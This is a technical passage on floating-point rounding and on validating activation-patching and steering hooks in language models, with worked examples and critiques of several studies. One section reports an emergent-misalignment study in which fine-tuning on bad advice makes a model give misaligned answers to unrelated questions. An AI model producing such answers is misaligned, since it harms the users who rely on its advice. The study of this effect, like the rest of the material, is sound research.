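The error reaches its worst case only if every coordinate of the sum is just above a power of two, where the spacing is largest relative to the number, and halfway between two representable values. Real coordinates are more scattered. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere within half a spacing of zero, its root-mean-square size is the spacing divided by √12, or 0.29 of a spacing. Averaging over numbers spread between one power of two and the next gives a typical error of about 0.4u‖h + v‖, or 40% of the bound. For the 1% edit, the typical error is 16% of the edit's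 norm in bfloat16 and 2% in float16.

For bfloat16 in the bottom row, the error can't exceed 100% of v, so the formula's bound of 391% is too loose. Rounding picks the representable number nearest to hᵢ + vᵢ, and the unedited hᵢ is representable, so the written value is never further from the target than hᵢ was. At worst, rounding removes the edit to a coordinate or doubles it. With normally distributed coordinates, rounding removes most edits of this size, and the total error is roughly 80% of v.

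In a stream 8,192 numbers wide, scattered rounding errors point almost entirely at right angles to v. A 16% error therefore changes the component along v by only about 0.2% (16% divided by √8192), and the model gets nearly the intended push plus a small random-looking vector. The push shrinks noticeably only when rounding erases the edit in many coordinates.

### One coordinate: adding 0.2 to 100

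To see the loss in a single coordinate, suppose h is 100 and v is 0.2 there, so the intended value is 100.2.

| Format | Spacing between 64 and 128 | Written value | Realized displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0625 | 100.1875 | 0.1875 |
| float32 | 0.0000076 | 100.199997 | 0.199997 |

Hardware adds two bfloat16 numbers by aligning their exponents, adding the digits, normalising the sum and rounding it to seven fraction bits, as Qiu and Yao describe. In binary, 100 is 1.1001000 × 2⁶, and 0.2 is about 1.1001101 × 2⁻³. Aligning the exponents shifts the digits of 0.2 nine places to the right, so its leading 1 lands in the ninth place after the point. Rounding keeps only seven places, and the shifted digits add up to less than half a unit in the seventh, so the sum rounds back to 100.

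In bfloat16, adding 2⁻⁷ to 1 gives 1.0078125, but adding 2⁻⁸ gives 1 (Aviss, 2026, *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*).

As the steering strength increases, the edit reappears in jumps. If each unit of strength adds 0.2 to this coordinate, strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should move it by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In bfloat16 they move it by 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A plot of effect against strength could therefore show steps that come from the number format rather than from how the model uses the direction. When an edit changes thousands of coordinates, they jump at different strengths, which usually smooths out the steps. An edit to only one coordinate or a handful doesn't get this smoothing.

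### Large coordinates lose small edits first

Rounding removes an edit that is smaller than half the spacing between adjacent representable values, and that spacing grows with the coordinate's magnitude. In bfloat16, adding 0.2 to a coordinate of 50 increases it by 0.25, but adding 0.2 to a coordinate of 100 leaves it unchanged. At 1,000, where the spacing is 4, even an edit of 1.9 is lost.

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Rounding erases small edits to these coordinates first, and their size can also make the bound much larger than the actual error. Suppose that 8,191 coordinates have a size of about 1 and the last one is 1,000, so the length of h is about 1,004. A v that is 1% as long, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by about 0.11. The bound is still 39%, because the largest coordinate supplies nearly all of ‖h‖. Rounding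 erases the whole edit to that coordinate, but each of the others is off by at most 0.004, so the total error is less than 4% of v.

If v instead lies entirely along the large coordinate, adding 10 to 1,000 gives 1,010. This is halfway between the bfloat16 numbers 1,008 and 1,012 and rounds to 1,008, so a fifth of the edit is lost.

Two edits with the same length can therefore have very different rounding errors, which a ratio of lengths doesn't reveal. Comparing |vᵢ| with half the spacing at hᵢ for each coordinate reveals the difference before the experiment is run, using only a recorded activation.

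### Casting before or after the addition

A script can add v in float32 and cast the sum to 16 bits, or cast v to 16 bits and do the addition in that precision. The first method rounds once, with an error of at most u|hᵢ + vᵢ|. The second also rounds v before the addition, which introduces another error of up to u|vᵢ|.

For a small steering vector, this extra error hardly matters. In bfloat16 it is at most 0.39% of v, compared with up to 39% from rounding the sum. It can still change the result when the sum is close to the midpoint between two bfloat16 values. If h is 100 and v is 0.2501, the float32 sum is just over 100.25, the midpoint between 100 and 100.5, so it rounds up to 100.5. Casting v to bfloat16 first changes it to 0.25, which puts the sum exactly on the midpoint, and the tie rounds to 100.

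Casting first causes a larger relative error when the edit cancels most of the activation, because the rounding error is proportional to v and little of the activation remains. Suppose a script patches by adding the difference between the donor and recipient activations, and one coordinate is 1.25 in the donor and −100 in the recipient. The difference is 101.25. Float32 holds this exactly, and adding it to −100 gives 1.25. If the script casts the difference to bfloat16 first, it becomes 101, and the written value is 1, which is 20% too low. Assigning the donor's activation directly avoids the subtraction and addition.

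Repeated additions are another good reason to stay in float32 until the end. Adding 0.2 to 100 ten times in bfloat16 leaves 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. A running total of ones stops growing at 256 for the same reason. Adding the ten edits together in float32 first gives 2, so the written value is 102.

The final tensor's type doesn't show which order the script used. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* makes the same point about model code in general. For two operations f and g, a program can round the result of f before passing it to g, or keep it in float32 and round only the result of g. Both versions return a bfloat16 tensor, but g gets different inputs.

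### Removing a direction, matching a norm, preserving a sum

Some edits are meant to have an exact property, such as no component left along a chosen direction. Rounding usually breaks the property slightly.

In exact arithmetic, the result of a projection, w = h − (h·v)v, has no component along v. Casting w to bfloat16 adds a rounding error to every coordinate, which can restore a component along v of up to 0.39% of the length of w. Scattered errors mostly cancel, so with 8,192 coordinates the restored component is usually about 0.002%. An activation's component along an unrelated direction is typically about 1.1% of the activation's length, so rounding restores less than 0.2% of what the projection removed.

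Rounding before the subtraction can leave more of the component behind. If the script casts v to 16 bits first, its length may no longer be exactly 1. If the length is 1.003, the script subtracts 1.006 times the component, which leaves 0.6% of it pointing in the opposite direction. Similarly, if the dot product h·v is 1% too small, 1% of the component remains. It is best to do the whole calculation in float32 and cast only w to 16 bits.

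Some experiments rescale the edited activation to its original length, or norm, so that only its direction changes. The final cast to bfloat16 changes the norm by at most 0.39%, and usually by a few thousandths of a percent, because some coordinates round up and others round down. A check of the norm therefore needs a tolerance, since testing for exact equality would reject a correct edit.

The errors stop cancelling when many coordinates have the same absolute value. The edit in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* replaces each weight's absolute value with the vector's average and keeps the sign, which should preserve the sum of the absolute values. But equal values all round the same way. For a vector of 4,096 weights, the length the study edits in Llama-3-8B, an average absolute value of 0.01 should give a sum of 40.96. Bfloat16 stores 0.01 as about 0.0100098, so the sum becomes 41.

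This 0.1% error is unlikely to matter to the study. Its formula gives the length of the edit, relative to the length of the weight vector, as the standard deviation of the weights' absolute values divided by their root mean square. For normally distributed weights this ratio is about 0.6, so the edit is hundreds of times larger than the rounding error.

Rounding can also affect attention patterns. If a researcher replaces a token's attention weights with 1/3 on each of three tokens, bfloat16 stores each weight as 0.33398, and the weights sum to 1.002 instead of 1.

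### Differences that later additions round away

An edit can reach the model intact and still be partly lost in later blocks, because a bfloat16 model rounds the residual stream again after every addition. The stream's values usually grow in magnitude with depth, and the spacing between representable values grows with them, so a difference that bfloat16 preserved at block 5 may be lost to rounding at block 40.

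Suppose a coordinate is 10 in the unedited run and 10.0625, the next bfloat16 number, in the edited run. If the next MLP adds 60 in both runs, the sums are 70 and 70.0625, which both round to 70, so the difference disappears. If the MLP adds 60.25 instead, the sums round to 70 and 70.5, and the difference is eight times the original.

If such sums were equally likely to fall anywhere between two adjacent bfloat16 numbers, rounding would erase the difference seven times in eight and make it eight times too large the other time, so the average difference would be correct. A single prompt could still give a misleading result, but averaging over many prompts would help.

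The edit can also have effects that remain after the difference in the stream is lost, because the layers before that point read the edited vector and their outputs may have changed in response. In the example, the MLP would probably add slightly different amounts in the two runs. But the stream no longer carries the original difference unchanged to the later layers.

### Residual sums don't land at random

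Several of the estimates above assume that numbers are spread evenly between representable values. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* tested this assumption in three Qwen-family models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It divides each number x by the local bfloat16 spacing and calls the fractional part the phase. A phase of 0 means that x is representable, and a phase of 0.5 means that it is halfway between two representable values. If phases are uniform and unrelated to the spacing, the rounding errors average to zero.

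The study ran 256 prompts per model and recorded values for 270,510 to 1.3 million generated tokens. It measured how uneven the phases were by taking the root mean square of the first 16 Fourier magnitudes of their distribution. This score is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 if every number has the same phase. Its median across layers was at most 0.0008 for the outputs of the projections, attention and normalisation, but between 0.443 and 0.472 for residual sums.

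This may be because both numbers in a residual sum are already in bfloat16, so their sum can have only a few phases. For example, if the stream's value is between 64 and 128, its spacing is 0.5, and if the layer adds a number between 16 and 32, that number is a multiple of 0.125. The sum's phase can then only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, as long as the sum stays below 128. The study's Fourier spectra fit this explanation, because the magnitudes for residual sums are larger at even frequencies, and larger still at multiples of four and eight.

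Rounding can be unbiased even when the phases are unevenly distributed, because phases of 0.25 and 0.75 produce opposite errors and a phase of 0 produces none. But exact ties are much more common than they would be with random numbers, and the last binary digit determines whether each one rounds up or down. How much the errors cancel then depends on the particular values, so the estimate of 0.4u‖h + v‖ is only a rough guide for the additions that follow an edit. The estimate is more reliable for the edit itself when v is in float32, because adding v can then give the sum almost any phase.

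### Comparing a measured change with the format's precision

The coordinate-by-coordinate comparison also works on changes measured inside a running model. Aviss applies it to a modified 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that can process the same token up to four times before choosing the next one. The comparison is used to test whether the hidden state really changes between these passes or differs only by rounding error. Each of the model's 62 layers saves its output and mixes it into the next computation. Just before the MLP, the layer replaces h with (1 − α)h + αs, where s is the normalised saved state and α is a learned weight for each coordinate, between 0.024 and 0.035.

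For each coordinate, Aviss divides the change between the first and second pass by 2⁻⁷|h|. This divisor is twice the largest possible rounding error and equals one to two bfloat16 spacings. A ratio above 1 therefore means the coordinate changed by more than a single rounding in each pass could cause.

| Layer | Median ratio | Coordinates with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 71.9% |
| 15 | 11.1 | 90.4% |
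| 30 | 17.7 | 92.6% |
| 45 | 25.2 | 93.3% |
| 61 | 28.9 | 92.0% |

Across all 62 layers and about 118 million measurements, 91.3% of the ratios were above 1. Aviss concludes that the changes come from real computation on different inputs.

Layer 0 gives the best evidence for this because little computation separates the mixing step from the measurement. Most coordinates there moved by more than the threshold, although 28.1% did not. The much higher ratios in later layers are weaker evidence because the threshold allows for only one rounding in each pass. By layer 61, both passes have gone through 61 earlier layers that also rounded their results, and those layers can amplify differences caused by rounding as well as real ones.

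The 91.3% figure also covers only 353 of the 1,980 positions in the study. Aviss chose the positions where the set of the 1,024 largest coordinates changed most between the first and fourth pass. Aviss argues that this doesn't select for large changes, because set membership and the size of a change are different measurements. But a large change is more likely to alter the set, so the figure probably overstates what happens at the other 82% of positions. Even at the selected positions, the share of ratios above 1 is only 62.5% between the second and third pass and 61.4% between the third and fourth.

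In a separate argument, Aviss compares α directly with 2⁻⁷. The smallest α is 3.08 times 2⁻⁷, which Aviss treats as enough even in the case least favourable to the paper's conclusion. But that case assumes that s and h differ by as much as |h|. If they differ by less than about a third of |h|, a coordinate with the smallest α moves by less than the threshold.

Repeated runs with the same settings produced identical tokens, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. It is still unclear how much the later layers amplify a tiny difference. Aviss could measure this by moving each coordinate at layer 0 by one bfloat16 spacing, running the rest of the model and calculating the same ratios at every layer. If these ratios also rose to around 29, the high values at layer 61 would be weak evidence that the original change was real.

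## Testing the path with edits whose outcome is known

Coding errors of the kind described above usually affect every prompt in the same way, so a researcher can find most of them by running one or two prompts with an edit whose result they can predict exactly. If the logits don't match the prediction, the code is wrong. This test takes only a few forward passes, compared with 2,240 patched runs in the Llama sweep.

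Unlike inspecting vectors, testing with an edit whose outcome is known doesn't require the researcher to guess which mistake to look for. A hook that never runs, a dropped copy and a wrong token index can all produce the same symptom. The test also covers everything between the hook and the logits, whereas a vector printed inside a hook can look right even if the model never receives it.

### Changing nothing

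A null test runs the model with the editing code installed but set to change nothing. Its logits should match the unedited logits bit for bit, since both runs do the same arithmetic in the same order. It is worth running the unedited model twice first. If those two runs already differ, the null test can't require equality. (All the runs also need the same batch size, which can change the last digits by itself.)

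Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. The study adds a "fear" direction to see whether the model will rate more earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe. One hook multiplies chosen coordinates inside the MLPs by s, and another adds a steering vector with strength α to a block's output. Before starting the analysis, Zhou confirmed that setting s = 1 and α = 0 gave logits bit-identical to those of the model without hooks. Eight separate baseline runs also gave the same predictions for all 65 test buildings.

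But at those settings, Zhou's hooks return the original tensor without doing any arithmetic. The test shows that installing the hooks is harmless, but it would miss a mistake in the addition or in the cast that follows. A stricter test adds a vector of zeros using the same code as the real edit, which converts the activation to float32, does the addition and converts back. Every step is exact, so the logits should still match. Multiplying by 1 is also exact, so a strength of one is the null setting for the scaling edit in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

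The zero-vector test can detect a hook that doesn't cast its result back to bfloat16 under autocast, because some of the last digits in the logits will probably change.

Some edits have no setting that leaves the activation exactly unchanged, such as the earlier control condition that took a state apart and reassembled it. Returning the original tensor makes the control exact but skips the arithmetic, which then needs a separate test.

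Zhou's code also checks every forward pass for non-finite values and aborts any run that produces a NaN. In a script that compares logits, `if difference > tolerance: raise` misses a NaN difference because the comparison is false. `if not difference <= tolerance: raise` catches it.

### Writing an activation back where it came from

A self-patch records an activation and writes it back in a second run of the same prompt. The output should stay the same, as in a null test, but the test also depends on the recording and writing code both working and using the same layer and position.

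If a script is off by one in the list of hidden states and overwrites block 20's output with its input, the self-patch removes everything that block added and the logits change. A null test would still pass, because it adds zeros and doesn't use the recorded vector. A self-patch would probably also have exposed the misaligned layer numbering that Marín found in StableLM-2.

vLLM keeps the residual stream in two tensors, r and m, that add up to it. If a script records r + m and writes it over m, the next block receives 2r + m, and the self-patch fails, as it should. But if the script records and overwrites only m, the self-patch passes, even if the researcher mistakes m for the whole residual stream. The test can show that the script reads and writes the same site, but not that the plot labels that site correctly.

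For a copy in the model's own number format, the result should normally be bit-identical, although a fused model can be an exception.

### Counting the edits

A counter inside a hook shows whether the hook ran. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on narrow sets of bad advice, which also makes the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. During training, hooks at three layers project out a few directions associated with a reckless speaker. Nadaf removes the hooks before evaluating the model, so a run whose hooks never fired would look just like ordinary fine-tuning. The code therefore checks that the counter is above zero after the first training step, and Nadaf rejects any run in which the hooks never fired.

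The random control shows how easily a working hook that has little effect could be confused with a dead one. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. When the hooks projected out random directions, the figure was 27.5%, about what a dead hook would produce. The count of hook calls rules out a hook that never ran, but a hook that computed the projection and did not return the result would pass the same check.

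The main experiment gives better evidence that the control worked. It used the same hooks with the reckless-speaker directions, and the rate fell to 0.0%. This shows that the hooks can change what the model learns, so the 27.5% is probably a real result about random directions.

A hook can also run far more often than it edits. Senthil Kumar's hook skips the edit on every pass after the prompt, so for an answer of 4,096 tokens it would run 4,096 times and edit once. The counter should sit next to the line that writes the vector, after any conditions that might skip it, and record how many positions the line changed, so that an empty slice adds zero. The researcher can then compare the total with the exact number of edits expected, which is stricter than checking that it is above zero.

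### Turning one run's output into another's

To test the path, a researcher can make an edit that must change the output by a known amount. The simplest such edit replaces the final block's output at the recipient's last position with the donor's. The next-token logits depend only on that vector, so the recipient run must produce the donor's logits, up to rounding. This is true for any pair of prompts and requires no theory of how the model works.

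In the John and Mary example, the logit difference, Mary minus John, must rise from −3.202 to 3.337. If it stays at −3.202, the edit never reached the logits. If it takes any other value, the code probably wrote the wrong vector or wrote to the wrong place. Comparing logits across the whole vocabulary is a better test, because a faulty patch could get one difference right by chance. The tolerance can be generous. In a bfloat16 model with logits around 20, rounding could explain a discrepancy of 0.125 or 0.25, but not one of 6.

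For Llama, the last item in the list of hidden states that Transformers returns is the vector after the final normalisation. If the test writes this vector to the output of the last block, the model normalises it twice and produces the wrong logits. The donor vector should instead come from a hook on the last block.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) used this edit to narrow down the cause of a failed experiment. One of its tests asks a model whether a quantity exceeds a threshold and reads the logits for "Yes" and "No". A reference control didn't match the calculated distribution, but replacing the final layer's hidden state reproduced the source model's distribution. That ruled out a failed write at the final layer, and the study attributed the mismatch to the question format rather than the patching code. Its tests on raw sequence completions, which don't use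 a yes-or-no question, support this explanation because their results tracked the calculated expectations.

Passing the test at the final block doesn't prove that a hook on block 20 works. To test that hook, the researcher can use two prompts of the same length and copy the donor's residual stream into the other run at every position of block 20's output. All later blocks then receive the same input as in the donor run, so the logits must again match the donor's. Testing every block in Llama 3.3 70B this way takes 80 patched runs.

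The copy at block 20 also detects a scaling error that an edit at the final block can miss. If the donor vector is accidentally twice as long, an edit at the final block gives almost the same logits, because the final normalisation divides out the vector's length. At block 20, the later layers add their usual outputs to a stream that is twice as large as it should be, so the logits change. Of the two tests, only the single-position edit at the final block can reveal a wrong token index, because the copy at block 20 replaces every position.

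### The trouble with passing a null test

The main objection to null tests is that a hook whose edits never reach the model passes all of them, because the correct result is an unchanged output. For example, a hook on SmolVLA's bypassed layer wrappers would have passed Grant and colleagues' cosine-similarity check. Self-patches have the same weakness, and repeating them on more prompts doesn't fix it.

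Another problem is that cosine similarity can be close to 1 when the vectors differ in ways that matter. Zhou's steering adds a vector roughly 7% as long as the residual stream at a layer. If the two are at right angles, one such addition leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.998 between the edited and unedited activations. Yet this steering increased the number of unsafe buildings the model identified from 10 to 28 out of 37. A leftover hook that makes an edit of that size could easily pass a check that the cosine is near 1.

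Very large coordinates make cosine similarity even less sensitive. In the earlier example, 8,191 coordinates of the residual stream have a size of about 1 and the last one is 1,000. Setting all the smaller coordinates to zero still gives a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the original vector, and doubling the whole vector gives exactly 1. A null test should therefore compare every value for equality, or at least report the largest absolute difference.

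Two tests together answer the objection, provided both use the same hook as the experiment. The first is a null test, which should leave the logits bit-identical, and the second is an edit with a guaranteed outcome. A hook whose edits don't reach the model fails the second test. A hook that changes something it shouldn't will usually fail the first, even when the change is too small to exceed the second test's tolerance. Self-patches and counts are still useful for diagnosing a failure.

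| Error | Null test (adds zeros) | Self-patch | Count of edits | Guaranteed-outcome edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook never runs | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Edited copy never returned | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Recorded vector comes from one block too early | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Hook edits only the first prompt in a batch | Missed | Missed | Caught if it counts prompts | Caught on the other prompts |
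| Stream left in float32 under autocast | Usually caught | Usually caught | Missed | Probably missed |

The error in the fourth row is a reason to run the tests with the same batch size as the real experiment, since a single prompt would hide it. The two tests also don't check the steering vector itself. A script can compute the vector with the wrong sign and still deliver it correctly, and replacing the whole residual stream doesn't show whether bfloat16 rounds away a much smaller edit.

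*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* alters activations in eight models and asks each model whether anything changed. In its main result, the answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Dead hooks would give the same result, so the study had to rule them out. It included each type of edited object, such as a residual-stream site or an attention head, only after tests specific to that type had confirmed that the intervention worked as intended.

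It also trained a linear classifier to tell altered from unaltered activations in two of the models. At the edited site, the classifier was right on 95.8% of new examples in one model and 75.0% in the other. Classifiers trained on activations from deeper layers made no errors, right up to the last layer before the answer, so the edit had travelled through the model in both cases. Accuracy at the edited site alone wouldn't prove that the model used the edit, because a recording could contain a change that no later computation read. Unlike an edit with a guaranteed outcome, the classifier doesn't check that the change was the one the researchers intended. For the other six models, the evidence depends on the object-specific tests.

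### What the key-value-cache experiment patched

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, base a causal conclusion on patches that had almost no effect. They run LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on mathematics word problems with and without a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model reprocesses the whole sequence for each new token. The two methods would agree in exact arithmetic, but in float16 the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. They measure the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

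To locate the source of the gap, Chodavarapu and Xu copied hidden states from the cached run into the uncached run and measured what share of the KL divergence this removed. Patching one layer at a time gave a median recovery of −0.019%. Patching every layer at once gave average recoveries of −5.34% for LLaMA-2, −2.56% for Mistral and −2.88% for Gemma, which means the gap grew slightly. They conclude that the difference must be in the key-value cache, because patching the residual stream didn't remove it. They acknowledge that this is an argument by elimination and leave patching the cache itself to future work.

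The patches covered each layer's hidden state at decode step 0, the first step after the prompt at which the two runs differ. The study used the 600 examples per model with the largest KL divergence and ran each for 32 steps. It doesn't state which token positions the patch replaced, and it reports no check that the patch was applied.

The position matters because the two runs produce tensors of different shapes. At this step, the cached run processes one token and produces one vector per layer, while the uncached run produces a vector for every token so far. If the code assigned the single vector to the whole output tensor, PyTorch would copy it to every position without raising an error, which would badly damage the computation in many of the single-layer patches. Recoveries for individual LLaMA-2 layers ranged from −107% to +56%, which is consistent with this error, but a correct patch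 that changed the generated text might also produce a wide range. The hook probably had some effect, because otherwise every KL divergence would be unchanged and every recovery would be zero.

The all-layer patch should already include an edit whose outcome is known. If it replaced the final block's output at the last position, the next-token logits at step 0 had to match those of the cached run, so the KL divergence at that step would be nearly zero, wherever the difference between the runs came from. Reporting that KL divergence would let readers check whether the write had worked.

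The published recovery figures don't establish whether the write worked, because the study doesn't make clear which steps they include. If they cover only step 0, a correct all-layer patch should recover about 100%, and −5.34% means that the write failed. If they average over all 32 steps, as the study's main KL measure does over its longer runs, a small recovery is possible even with a perfect patch. At step 1, the uncached run recomputes every activation from the tokens, so only the token chosen at step 0 carries over from the patched run. If all 32 steps contributed equally to the gap, removing it at one step would recover about 3%, though changes in the later text could push the average up or down.

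An edit with a guaranteed outcome would show whether the write succeeded, but a successful write wouldn't support the cache explanation, because the step-0 logits would match whether the difference began in the cache or somewhere else. Testing that explanation requires the experiment Chodavarapu and Xu propose, which is to swap the keys and values between the runs and measure whether the gap closes.

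The two runs may also have been reading different text. The average KL divergence in the main comparison was between 10.68 and 12.83, but the float16 runs in a separate test of the same models averaged only 0.112 to 0.122. At decode step 1, the cosine similarity between Mistral's cached and uncached hidden states was 0.015 after the first layer. A value that low can't plausibly come from rounding in one layer, but it can come from different input tokens. Once the runs choose different tokens, the KL divergence mostly measures the difference between two texts. If both runs were given the same tokens at every step, any remaining gap would come from the computation itself.

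## Reading back the stored vector and treating it as the intervention

Replacing a whole activation shows whether an edit reaches the model, but not how rounding affects a much smaller steering vector on the same path. A readback shows the effect of rounding by recording the written vector where the next computation receives it and comparing it with the intended vector. Some researchers treat the recorded vector, rather than the intended one, as the intervention.

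A good argument for treating the stored vector as the intervention is that the model computes only with that vector. If an edit changes a coordinate from 100 to 100.2 and bfloat16 rounds it back to 100, the edit to that coordinate cannot affect the output. The change that produced the result is the realized displacement, which is the stored vector minus the unedited activation. On this view, researchers should use that displacement to measure an edit's strength and direction, and match their controls to it.

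As the steering strength increases, that coordinate moves in jumps, so plotting the effect against the nominal strength can produce steps. Plotting it against the realized displacement removes them. Researchers often use a random vector of the same length as a control, but if the steering vector lies mostly along a few very large coordinates, rounding can erase more of it than of the random one, so the two edits have different lengths in the model. Readback needs only one extra recording and leaves the model in the format people use.

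However, the researcher usually wants to learn about the intended direction. If the rounding error is 80% as long as the steering vector, measuring the realized displacement accurately describes the edit, but the experiment still doesn't test that direction. Researchers therefore still need to compare the realized displacement with the intended vector.

### Proposed and realized writes

Clamping, like rounding, can make a model store something other than what the code proposed. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) add a 128-number state to a mixture-of-experts model, and each layer's router reads this state when it chooses experts. After each layer, the model proposes a change u to the state s, then stores s + u after clamping each coordinate to the range from −5 to 5. They call the stored change, new state minus old state, the realized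 write.

Suppose a coordinate is 4.7 and one layer's proposed write is 0.8. The clamp limits the coordinate to 5, so the realized write is 0.3. If the next layer's proposed write is −0.5, the coordinate falls to 4.5, but adding both proposed writes to 4.7 would give 5.0. If a later router's preference for one expert over another includes twice this coordinate, a record of proposed writes would put that preference 1.0 too high. Realized writes add up exactly, so Javat and Kazakov can divide the state's contribution to any later routing choice among the layers that wrote it.

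Subtracting one stored state from the other also accounts for rounding. The training runs kept the state in bfloat16, where the spacing between values from 4 to 8 is about 0.031, so adding 0.01 to a coordinate of 4.5 leaves it unchanged. The subtraction correctly gives zero for that coordinate.

An exact record of what the model stored doesn't show how much each write mattered. Javat and Kazakov removed individual writes and reran the model. The rank correlation between a write's recorded contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.823 in a Gemma-based model but only 0.369 in one based on SmolLM2. Multiplying each write by a gradient, which estimates how sensitive the later choice is to that write, raised the correlations to 0.890 and 0.769.

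### A readback procedure

For a steering edit, the readback goes like this:

1. Inside the editing hook, copy the activation before changing it. This is h.
2. Compute h + v in float32 and cast the sum to the model's format. This is the vector the model should receive.
3. Use a forward pre-hook on the next module to copy its input at the edited position. This is the written vector, w.
4. Check that w equals the result of step 2 bit for bit.
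5. Convert w and h to float64, subtract, and compare the realized displacement d = w − h with v.

Step 4 needs no tolerance, because both sides have already gone through the same rounding. If w equals h, the edit didn't reach the model. If w is off by one floating-point spacing in scattered coordinates, the script probably cast v before adding it, or something rounded the vector an extra time. Larger differences suggest a wrong position, layer or scale. Positions the hook wasn't supposed to edit should also match their original values exactly.

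Step 5 measures what the unavoidable rounding did:

```python
def compare(h, v, w):
    expected = (h.float() + v.float()).to(w.dtype)
    assert torch.equal(w, expected)
    d = w.double() - h.double()
    v = v.double()
    relative_error = (d - v).norm() / v.norm()
    cosine = (d @ v) / (d.norm() * v.norm())
    unchanged = ((d == 0) & (v != 0)).sum() / (v != 0).sum()
    return relative_error, cosine, unchanged
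```

Here is a four-coordinate example in which v is 0.2 everywhere:

| h | Written in bfloat16 | Realized displacement | Written in float16 | Realized displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 20 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 20.2031 | 0.2031 |
| 1 | 1.2031 | 0.2031 | 1.2002 | 0.2002 |
| −3 | −2.7969 | 0.2031 | −2.8008 | 0.1992 |

In bfloat16, the relative error is 52%, the cosine similarity between d and v is 0.86, and one coordinate in four is unchanged. But d is 95% as long as v, so the edit would look nearly perfect if you checked only its length. In float16, the relative error is 3.2% and no coordinate is unchanged.

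The script must compute the cosine between the two displacements, not between the whole activations, and report the relative error with it, because the cosine doesn't depend on length. The share of unchanged coordinates helps explain a large error. A high share means v is too small for the format, while a low share may mean there is a mistake in the code. If the whole edit vanishes, d has length zero and the cosine is undefined, so the script should report that case separately.

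### When the recorder runs before the edit

PyTorch runs a module's forward hooks in the order the script registered them, and passes each hook the output as the previous hooks left it. If the recording hook runs before the editing hook, it receives the unedited output, even though the edit reaches the next block. A researcher might then conclude that the edit failed and apply it again, which doubles the steering strength.

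A recorder installed after the editing hook can still run before it. A hook installed with `prepend=True` runs before the module's existing hooks, and hooks that cover every module run before hooks on a particular one. The hidden states that Transformers returns are also a poor substitute for a recorder, because in newer versions the library's own capture code may run before the researcher's hook.

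The readback also depends on whether the recorder copies the tensor. If the recorder runs before the editing hook and saves only a reference, an in-place edit changes the saved tensor too, and the readback seems to work. If the editing hook instead returns a new tensor, the same recorder shows the old values. With `.clone()` in the recorder, the readback shows the old values in both cases, which reveals that the recorder ran too early.

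A pre-hook on the next module avoids most of this, because PyTorch calls it only after all the hooks on the edited module have finished. It should be the last pre-hook on that module, in case another one changes the input. For the last block, the next module is the final normalisation. If the next module receives its input by keyword, the recorder must be registered to receive keyword arguments. In vLLM, it must add the two tensors that make up the residual stream.

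### Matching strength on stored patches

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) base the experimental design in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* on stored vectors. Given the same sparse autoencoder and activation, different algorithms can choose different weights (a "code") for the autoencoder's directions. The researchers test whether patches built from different codes have the same effect.

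The experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with pairs of sentences that call for different grammatical answers, such as "is" and "are". For a fixed group of 6 or 12 directions, the script subtracts the recipient's weights from the donor's, turns the difference back into a vector and adds it to the recipient's activation. The reference patch uses weights from the autoencoder's encoder, and an alternative patch uses weights refitted by nonnegative least squares, which finds the best reconstruction without negative weights.

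A longer patch often has a larger effect, so Zhang and colleagues rescale the alternative before comparing it with the reference. They try matching the total length of the patch over all token positions, matching the length at each position separately, and matching the KL divergence the patch causes in the model's output.

The transformer blocks run in float16. The study saves the patched activation x in that format and treats x − h, not the vector originally computed from the weights, as the patch. To scale the patch by α, it writes

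FP16(h + α(x − h)),

with the inner arithmetic in float64 and a single rounding to float16 at the end. Float64 can hold the difference between any two finite float16 numbers exactly. Setting α = 0 therefore gives back h, and setting α = 1 gives back x, with no rounding error in either case. These two settings provide a null test and a replay of the original patch.

For other values of α, the patch must be measured again after rounding. If h is 100 and x is 100.1875 at some coordinate, the stored patch there is 0.1875. Scaling it by 1.2 should give 0.225, but float16 numbers near 100 are 0.0625 apart, so the written value is 100.25. The patch is then 0.25, which is larger by a third instead of a fifth.

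This method also scales up the rounding error already in x. Scaling the original float32 patch would avoid that, but α = 1.2 would no longer mean 1.2 times the patch the model first received. Zhang and colleagues want to compare interventions the model has run, so starting from x makes sense. The inherited error is usually small in float16.

The study's tolerances allow for rounding in the stored format. Patches constructed to match the reference patch's length must have a relative length error of at most 10⁻⁷ before the cast and 0.001 afterwards. Rescaled patches must also be within 0.001 of the reference length after rounding. If the reference patch is zero, the realized displacement must be exactly zero. A patch that misses the tolerance, or has an undefined scaling factor, still counts as an attempt but is left out of the matched comparison.

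These rules excluded few inputs when the study matched total length. Across the five original comparisons, total-length and KL matching both succeeded on 569 of 570 inputs. Total-length and position-by-position matching both succeeded on 533. These included 109 of 112 inputs for Llama with its smaller dictionary of 32,768 directions, but only 24 of 42 in a test of "himself" and "herself". Position-by-position matching is harder because one position with a very short patch can disqualify the whole input. In total-length matching, longer patches at other positions make that position's error a small part of the total.

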